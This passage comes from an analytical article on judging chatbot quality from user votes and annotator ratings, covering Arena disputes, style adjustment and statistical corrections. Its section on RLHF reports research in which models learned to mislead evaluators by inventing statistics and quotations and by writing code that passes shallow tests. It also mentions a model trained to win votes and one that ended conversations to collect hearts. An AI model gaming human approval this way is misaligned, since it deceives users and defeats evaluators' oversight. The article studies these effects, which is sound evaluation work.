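The second verdict matters because people aren't always consistent. Thomas and colleagues cite a study in which judges who saw a document again gave it the same label only 52% of the time. The developer can't expect annotators to agree with users more often than users agree with their own earlier verdicts. But some users will change their minds for a good reason, such as having run the script, so the developer should ask what changed. If many thumbs up turn into thumbs down once people have tried the answer,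 the immediate clicks were measuring how convincing the answer looked.

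## Testing where casual users misjudge correctness

Users know exactly what they wanted from a chatbot, but they may still struggle to notice when a convincing answer is wrong. People ask about tax deadlines or drug doses because they don't know them, so if the chatbot confidently gives the wrong deadline, many will click thumbs up.

### The dispute over arena votes

The most public version of this objection is about Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena). In a blog post, Surge AI claims that the site's volunteers skim for two seconds, then reward answers that are long, heavily formatted or confident. Surge AI analysed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

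In one of its examples, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The rectangular pan has an area of 117 square inches and the round one about 64, so the voter chose the wrong answer. Anyone with a calculator could have found the mistake, so this looks more like carelessness than a lack of expertise.

The 52% figure is weaker evidence than the example. Surge AI doesn't explain how it chose the votes, who re-judged them, how it counted ties or where the two seconds come from. If every vote were a choice between two answers, two people choosing at random would disagree 50% of the time. Disagreement of 52% could therefore mean that voters choose almost at random, that the answers were about equally good, or that Surge AI picked votes that looked wrong.

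Both companies have money at stake. Surge AI sells annotation by paid workers, so it gains if developers stop trusting volunteers. Arena sells rankings and analytics to AI developers. Sacra's investor report *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* estimates that Arena's annualised revenue reached $100 million in June 2026.

Arena defends volunteers in general terms but doesn't address Surge AI's figures. It argues that volunteers vote out of genuine interest, can skip a vote when unsure, and include specialists whom labelling firms can't hire. These points are plausible, but they don't show how often voters are right.

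### Comparing voters with experts

Arena's founders had tested this earlier in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). They randomly selected 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-13b, as well as battles between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two experts judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

| | Against Llama-2-13b | Against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Voters agreed with each expert | 72.8% and 77.8% | 73.8% and 83.1% |
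| The experts agreed with each other | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate among voters | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate with each expert | 89.4% and 86.9% | 82.5% and 89.4% |

Agreement above 70% is weaker evidence than it seems because GPT-4 Turbo won most of these battles, so people would often have agreed by chance. Someone who always picked GPT-4 Turbo without reading would have matched the first expert on about 89% of the Llama battles, more than the real voters did. Assuming no ties, the win rates imply a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, between about −0.1 and 0.4 for voters and experts. For the two experts, it would be about 0.5 in the first set of battles and 0.2 in the second.

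Single votes are therefore poor evidence about which answer is better, but the totals are more useful. Voters picked the same overall winner as the experts, by a smaller margin, as we would expect if some votes were informed and others close to random. In a preliminary draft, *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) also finds that the quality voters perceive in a model is strongly associated with its benchmark results. This is evidence against the idea that voters reward only appearance.

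Surge AI is right, though, that voters sometimes miss factual errors. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between voters and experts to voters who made mistakes or overlooked such errors. The experts were graduate students at Berkeley who spent three to five minutes on each comparison and checked facts with a search engine. They can't have been specialists in every subject visitors asked about, so much of their advantage probably came from taking time and checking sources.

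Voters do better when they can see whether an answer works. *BigCodeArena* (2025) asked two programmers with over five years' experience to re-judge 470 conversations from a site for comparing code, running the code before they decided. They agreed with the original voters 80.4% and 86.0% of the time (kappas of 0.61 and 0.72), and with each other 83.2% of the time (0.67). By this measure, the voters were about as reliable as the programmers.

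*Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (2025) reports a similar result for animations of a human figure made of dots. Members of the public agreed with experts 84% to 89% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other about 95% of the time. Most people can tell by looking whether a figure walks naturally, which they can't do for a factual claim such as a tax deadline.

### Adjusting votes for style

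In August 2024, Arena began to estimate how much a model's score owed to style. As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, the usual formula predicts each vote from the difference between two models' strengths. They added a term for style:

chance that A wins = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ × z)

For length, z is based on the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. An answer of 40 tokens (words or parts of words) against one of 20 gives 20 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives about 0.02. The data determine γ, the weight voters seem to give to length. Headings, bold text and lists get similar terms.

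Length had the largest effect of the style features. After the adjustment for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. LMArena's later *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the adjustment to tone and emojis, and gave length about eight times the weight of headings. It also found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

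These results confirm that style and votes are correlated, but not that style causes all of the difference. A longer answer may win because it includes a step that the shorter one leaves out, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their adjustment can't tell such an answer from a padded one. The adjustment could therefore remove some of the effect of real quality along with the effect of padding.

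An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick offers more direct evidence that a developer can train a model to win votes. In a statement quoted by Willison, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version for human preference. The ordinary version did significantly worse on Arena's site, according to The Decoder. The gap doesn't show that the experimental version made more factual errors.

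Other companies now make similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, for example, describes a rival ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. If two answers have the same length and tone but one gives the wrong deadline, these adjustments can't help identify the correct one.

### Rankings from experts

Arena introduced an expert ranking in November 2025, which uses only the hardest prompts from expert users. According to Arena's *Studying the Frontier*, it separates models that look equal in the general ranking:

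| | General score | Expert score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |

On the usual Elo scale, Opus has about a 49% chance of beating Grok based on the general scores and about a 65% chance based on the expert scores. Arena adjusted both rankings for style, so length and formatting are unlikely to explain the difference.

Better judges may not explain it either, because the questions changed too. Opus might be better at hard questions, in which case casual voters might have preferred it on the same prompts. Arena (2026) also refers to "expert contributors" on a help page without explaining how it identifies them. To isolate the effect of expertise, Arena would need to show the same pairs of answers to experts and casual voters.

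*SciArena* (2025) argues that a broad, non-expert user base is inadequate for questions about scientific literature. It collected its first 20,832 votes from 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications.

### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Missed errors do more harm when a developer trains on the judgments, because the model can learn which errors people miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks with known correct answers. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT.) In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

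The researchers trained models with three imperfect rewards. The first was modeled on the verdicts of people who had judged arguments without a time limit, and the second on Chatbot Arena votes. The third went to programs that passed the two simplest tests for a problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. New evaluators then judged 250 questions per task.

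| Reward used in training | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models were barely more accurate than before, but people approved of their answers more often. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance at choosing between the two answers.

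The evaluators were qualified and careful. The reading evaluators were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The programming evaluators were ten engineering and computer science students with Python experience. Both groups spent at least as long on the trained models' answers as on the original models' answers.

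The trained models' mistakes were more persuasive. In the reading task, the models invented statistics and quotations that evaluators found convincing. In the programming task, they wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators relied on their own tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but it typically failed the first test an evaluator tried.

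Lack of time probably explains much of the trouble with reading. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words), and evaluators had three minutes. At 240 words a minute, they could read about a fifth of a passage. The official correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed rewards, rather than training in general, caused the problem. The models were small and are now old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current chatbots. The evaluators within each task also had similar skills, so we can't tell from the experiment how much an expert would have helped.

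### Correcting approval rates for missed errors

A developer can measure how often people miss errors and adjust the approval rate accordingly. Let c be the share of answers that are correct, a the share of correct answers that users approve, and f the share of wrong answers that they approve. If everyone rates, then

approval = c × a + (1 − c) × f

and therefore

**c = (approval − f) ÷ (a − f)**

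Suppose a developer retrains a model, and the new version is no more accurate but explains its mistakes more persuasively:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (c) | 60% | 60% |
| Correct answers approved (a) | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers approved (f) | 60% | 75% |
| Approval | 78% | 84% |

Approval rises by six points although accuracy hasn't changed. If the developer used the old value of f to correct the new approval rate, the formula would give an accuracy of 80%, which is 20 points too high. The developer therefore needs to measure f again whenever the model changes. If users approve right and wrong answers equally often, like the people with tax questions who approved of everything, a − f is zero and their ratings contain no information about correctness.

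To estimate a and f, the developer can have specialists check a random sample of the model's answers, then show those answers to recruited people who resemble the model's users. The sample should contain mistakes the model actually made, because planted errors may be easier to spot.

### Paying people doesn't give them knowledge

Paying annotators may not solve the problem Surge AI found with volunteers. Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators and offered bonuses for accuracy, but the evaluators still approved most of the wrong answers in the reading task. An annotator with no legal training and only three minutes to spare is in much the same position as the person who asked the legal question.

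More detailed rating forms may not help either. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that people rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Scoring accuracy and other qualities separately significantly improved AI judges' ratings but not crowdworkers', probably because a separate accuracy score helps little when the rater doesn't know the facts.

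A developer can test whether judges need expertise or just more time and a search engine by giving the same answers to specialists and non-specialists. Half of each group would judge quickly from the text alone, and the other half would get ten minutes and a search engine. If non-specialists with a search engine catch nearly as many errors as specialists, the developer can pay non-specialists to spend longer instead of hiring specialists. This may well work for tax deadlines, but it seems less likely to work for a subtle flaw in a medical diagnosis, where non-specialists may not know what to search for.

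Experts also make mistakes and disagree. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed only 58% of the time. We would expect that rate if opinion on each pair were split 70 to 30. An AI judge matched individual experts 68% of the time, more often than they matched one another, but a judge could do that by always siding with the majority, without knowing more than the experts did. These figures are all rough because there were only ten pairs.

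Disagreement among experts is less worrying when no answer is clearly right. The undergraduates who rated open-ended answers for Zhao and colleagues agreed very little, even when one model was much stronger than the other. *Ideation Arena* (2026), which collected over 6,000 votes from 105 active researchers on research proposals, calls the task inherently subjective. Its votes can show which proposals researchers find promising, but only carrying out the research would show which work. By contrast, if experts disagree about a tax deadline, at least one of them is wrong, and they can look up the date.

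### What users can judge for themselves

| Quality | Can the user judge it? | What a reliable check requires |
|---|---|---|
| Tone and length | Yes, on reading the answer | The user's own opinion |
| Effort saved | Yes, after using the answer | A question later on |
| Whether code runs | Yes, by running it | Tests that include unusual inputs |
| Factual accuracy | Only if she knows the subject or looks it up | Time and a good source |
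| Safety of medical or legal advice | Seldom | A specialist who knows the case |
| Long-run effects | Not when she clicks | Following users over time |

One click can't capture whether a user enjoyed an answer, whether it was correct and whether it helped her. If a chatbot calls a weak business plan brilliant, the user can accurately report that she enjoyed the answer, but she can't yet know that the plan will fail or that the praise will stop her from fixing it. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers because the answers were flattering, assertive or long.

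A product can make some qualities easier to judge. Voters on BigCodeArena could run the code, so they didn't have to guess from its appearance whether it worked. A chatbot could link each factual claim to the passage that supports it. This could lower the verifiability barrier that Sharma and colleagues identified, but only for users who open the link.

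## Choosing and combining the two sources

Most developers need both users and annotators, but for different jobs. This table gives a starting point for six common ones.

| Job | Source to use | Check first | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding failures | Users' complaints, plus specialists' checks of unrated responses | Can every group of users find the feedback button? | Specialists keep finding faults that no user reported |
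| Estimating average satisfaction | A random sample of users, asked about their own requests | How many of them answer? | Late answers differ from early ones |
| Ranking models | Users' blind choices between two responses | Is the order random, and do a few people cast most of the votes? | The winner changes after an adjustment for length |
| Checking facts | Specialists with time and sources | Do they agree when they work separately? | They miss errors planted as a test |
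| Enforcing a policy | Annotators with written guidelines | How well did they agree before any filtering? | They cite different rules for similar responses |
| Training a reward model | Annotators' comparisons, with user feedback as a smaller part | Does the training count silence as disapproval? | Scores rise, but a random sample of users is no happier |

A complaint can be useful even if it isn't typical. If one user shows that the chatbot deleted her files, the fault exists whatever other users think of the product. The other jobs depend much more on who answered.

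Users should rank models on tone and other qualities they can judge, and specialists should compare the models' accuracy.

User feedback is also a poor guide to policy, because users seldom reward a correct refusal. Han and colleagues tried to remove such cases from their data with a safety classifier, but this hardly helped. They relied instead on a separate safety reward model trained on labels from expert annotators.

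### What happened when developers trained on user feedback

The advice on reward models is the least certain, because few projects have compared the two sources directly. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained BlenderBot 3x, an early chatbot, on ratings from both users and crowdworkers. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) built training data from complaints that users typed in conversations with ChatGPT. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also used typed feedback, along with a summary of each user's past preferences. Han and colleagues trained on the heart reactions that users gave to responses.

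| Project | User data | Compared with | Result | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 94,428 thumbs ratings | 22,928 crowdworker labels | Reward model 80.7% accurate with user data, 88.8% with crowdworker data | Crowdworkers |
| Shi and colleagues | 20,281 pairs of responses | About 20,000 pairs ranked by GPT-4 | Win rate of 34.9% with user data, 32.5% with GPT-4's rankings (Phi 3 model) | GPT-4 Turbo |
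| Han and colleagues | 1 million responses, a tenth of them with hearts | Same training without hearts | 9.7% or 28% more hearts, depending on their weight | Users |
| Jin and colleagues | Conversations with 1,268 users | Similar training without the users' feedback | Win rate of 52.0% with feedback, 46.3% without | OpenAI's o3 |

Of these four, only Xu and colleagues compared users with paid annotators, in this case crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' labels produced a better reward model than the users' ratings did, with a quarter as much data, and adding the users' ratings raised its accuracy only to 89.2%. But the models were tested on predicting crowdworkers' verdicts, on responses where all three agreed. This gave the model trained on crowdworkers' labels an advantage, and the result doesn't show which model would have been better at predicting users' ratings.

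Xu and colleagues also trained small versions of the chatbot with different reward models. Training with a reward model based on users' ratings alone raised the share of good responses from 83.3% to 89.5%. A reward model based on users, crowdworkers and safety data raised it to 90.4%. The gap is small, and the second reward model also scored the responses, which probably favoured the chatbot trained with it.

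The evidence for the full-size BlenderBot 3x is better because both groups scored it. Crowdworkers approved of 94.4% of its responses, up from 85.3% for the previous version. Among users, thumbs up rose from 2.12% of responses to 3.47%, while thumbs down fell from 1.63% to 1.40%, so the positive share of ratings rose from 57% to 71%. Because the new version had learned from both sources, these gains are a good sign for combining them, but they don't show which source contributed more.

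Shi and colleagues' results provide little evidence about paid annotators, because the comparison data came from GPT-4. GPT-4 also found the users' complaints and wrote the improved responses in the version shown in the table. The user data didn't always give better results. Another small model, Qwen 2, scored slightly higher with GPT-4's rankings (40.6% against 39.4%). The requests in the user data were also almost six times as long on average, which could explain some of the differences.

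Most of the improvement that Jin and colleagues found didn't depend on what users had said. Before training, their model won 32.5% of comparisons with ChatGPT's original responses. Training on rewritten responses raised this to 46.3% when the rewriting model hadn't seen the users' feedback, and to 52.0% when it had. Without a filter to remove low-quality data, the method gained only 2.5 points. Ten recruited people also preferred the trained models to the original one about 73% of the time, but they hadn't made the requests themselves. Data from 1,268 people worked better than a similar amount from ten, which is relevant to concerns about heavy users.

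Han and colleagues' experiment shows most clearly how the choice of scorer can decide the result. They trained one version of Meta's assistant with a small weight on hearts and another with three times that weight. Hearts rose by 9.7% in the first version and 28% in the second, but scores from a helpfulness reward model trained on annotators' judgments fell by 4% and 16%. A developer would choose the second version if they looked only at hearts, and neither if they looked only at helpfulness scores.

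The second version also learned to end conversations unnecessarily, because farewells had often earned hearts. "Bye" appeared in 2.8% of its responses, up from 0.7%. Even the 28% gain amounted to only 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The 9.7% gain is less certain, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 19%. That interval was calculated as if every prompt were independent, but the researchers assigned whole users to each version, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

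User feedback may be more reliable for testing models than for training them. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, average scores from the heart reward model closely tracked the hearts users gave, with a correlation of 0.95. Han and colleagues suggest using the reward model to catch a drop in hearts before release, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. It would be a bad replacement for those checks because it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

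A language model used as the scorer may not be neutral. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang et al., 2026) studied 1.17 million answers to questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. When asked to write answers that would get more votes, language models added evidence and step-by-step reasoning, whereas the answers people had actually voted for tended to have more emotional appeal and more memorable wording. This suggests that models might also overvalue explicit reasoning when they judge answers, but the study mainly tested them as writers. The votes also came from anyone who read the answers, so they may not reflect what the askers wanted.

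Other results are also inconclusive. Liu and colleagues found that training on whether feedback was positive or negative had mixed effects, and Hong and colleagues' 2026 model, trained on user ratings, predicted feedback only about two points better than the best untrained model. None of these projects ran a fair test, which would train the same model once on users' judgments and once on annotators' judgments of the same responses, then have new users and new annotators compare the two versions blind. Until someone does, the safer choice is to use annotators' comparisons as the main reward and user signals as support, as Nie and colleagues did at Meta.

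### A double-labelled sample

A developer can use a *double-labelled sample*, in which users and annotators judge the same responses, to measure how much the two sources differ in its own product. Xu and colleagues came close to this when crowdworkers re-rated about 9,600 responses that users had already rated. The crowdworkers approved of 90% of the responses that users had liked and, after adjusting for how often users gave each reason, roughly half of those that users had disliked. But the users had chosen which responses to rate, and the comparison doesn't show why the two groups disagreed.

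A better procedure builds on the random-request test and has four steps:

1. Draw responses at random from all traffic, with at most one from each user.
2. Ask each user to write a sentence about what they need before the response appears, then ask whether the response met that need.
3. Have at least three annotators rate every response, including those whose users didn't answer. The annotators follow their usual guidelines and see neither the user's rating nor the sentence.
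4. Sort the disagreements by cause, using the tests below.

| Cause | Test | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| User error | A specialist finds a mistake that the user missed | Rely on specialists for this kind of request |
| Missing context | Annotators change their rating after reading the user's sentence | Have the chatbot ask for more detail |
| Guideline effect | New annotators with the same sentence but no guidelines side with the user | Change the guideline, or explain why it should stay |
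| Taste | The disagreement remains after the other three tests | Let users choose the style they want |

Suppose a user who wanted a two-line note to her manager rejects a 250-word letter that annotators approve of, and a specialist finds no mistakes in it. If the annotators change their minds after reading that she wanted two lines, they disagreed with her because they lacked context. If they still prefer the letter because their guidelines require a full explanation, but new annotators without those guidelines reject it, the guidelines caused the disagreement.

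The sorting won't be perfect, because a disagreement can have several causes and the last category will also include careless ratings. Repeat ratings can help estimate how many there are. Specialists will also find mistakes that the user noticed and the annotators missed, such as code that doesn't run. The developer should count those separately as annotator errors.

For a margin of error of 5 percentage points, the developer needs about 385 answers from users:

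n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 385

The two 0.5s assume that half of the users are satisfied, the case that requires the most answers. The resulting 385 answers are enough for the product as a whole, but a developer who wants the same precision for each of ten languages needs 3,850. If users and annotators disagree on a fifth of 385 responses, the developer has only 77 disagreements to sort, which is enough to identify the main causes but not to measure their shares precisely.

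The margin of 5 points also assumes that everyone in the sample answers. Suppose the developer asks 1,000 users and 385 reply, of whom 80% are satisfied. If only 60% of those who don't reply are satisfied, satisfaction across all 1,000 is 68%. The survey's estimate is 12 points too high, even though the usual margin of error is about 4 points.

The size of this error is

share of users who don't answer × difference in satisfaction between those who answer and those who don't

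For a difference of 20 points, this gives:

| Share of users who answer | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2 points |
| 75% | 5 points |
| 38.5% | 12 points |
| 10% | 18 points |

Inviting more users to give feedback wouldn't reduce this error, but the annotators' ratings can help detect it. If annotators approve of 82% of the responses that received user feedback and 70% of the rest, the users who gave no feedback probably received worse responses. Equal approval would be mildly reassuring, but those users might still be dissatisfied for reasons that annotators can't see.

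### Correcting a cheap judge with a small sample

It takes time and goodwill to get answers from users, whereas a language model can judge every response in the log. Its verdicts may be biased, though, and all 26 models that Hong and colleagues tested were too generous. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a small sample of trusted judgments to correct the average from a cheap judge:

**corrected average = judge's average on all traffic + (users' average on the sample − judge's average on the sample)**

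Suppose the judge scores 78% of all responses as good. On a random sample, it scores 80% as good, but only 73% of the users are satisfied. The judge is 7 points too generous on the sample, so the corrected figure is

78% + (73% − 80%) = 71%

This is 2 points lower than the users' own average. The judge scored the sample 2 points higher than the rest of the traffic, which suggests the sample happened to contain slightly better responses than usual.

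How much the judge improves precision depends on how often it agrees with users about individual responses. Suppose the sample has 400 responses:

| | User satisfied | User dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 264 | 56 |
| Judge disapproves | 28 | 52 |

The averages differ by only 7 points, but the judge and the users disagree on 84 responses, or 21%. To find the margin of error, the developer subtracts the judge's verdict from the user's for each response, counting approval as 1 and disapproval as 0. The variance of these differences is 0.21 − 0.07² ≈ 0.205, and the margin is

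1.96 × √(0.205 ÷ 400) ≈ 4.4 points

(This leaves out the random error in the judge's average on all traffic, which is tiny if the log has 100,000 responses.) The users' ratings alone would also have a margin of about 4.4 points, so this judge hasn't made the estimate more precise.

A more accurate judge would reduce the margin of error. If the judge approved only 32 responses that users disliked and rejected 4 that users liked, its approval rate would still be 7 points too high, but the margin of error would fall to 2.9 points. Without a judge, the developer would need ratings from about 930 users to be that precise.

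With a mediocre judge, the developer can apply only part of the adjustment:

corrected average = users' average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all traffic − judge's average on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. If the log is much larger than the sample, the value of λ that gives the most precise estimate is the covariance between the users' and the judge's verdicts divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts. In the table above, λ is 0.076 ÷ 0.16, or about 0.5. The corrected figure is then 72%, with a margin of 3.9 points.

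The sample has to come from the same traffic used to calculate the judge's overall average, and the developer mustn't adjust the judge to fit the sample. Otherwise, the judge could look more accurate on those responses than it is on the rest. The developer also needs a new sample whenever the chatbot changes.

Nonresponse can bias this correction too. Suppose only 40% of the invited users answered, and the judge overestimated satisfaction by 7 points for those who answered and 15 points for those who didn't. The average overestimate would be about 12 points, and true satisfaction would be 66%, not 71%.

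The trusted judgments also have to suit the question, so a developer who wants to know how many tax answers are correct should have accountants rate the sample.
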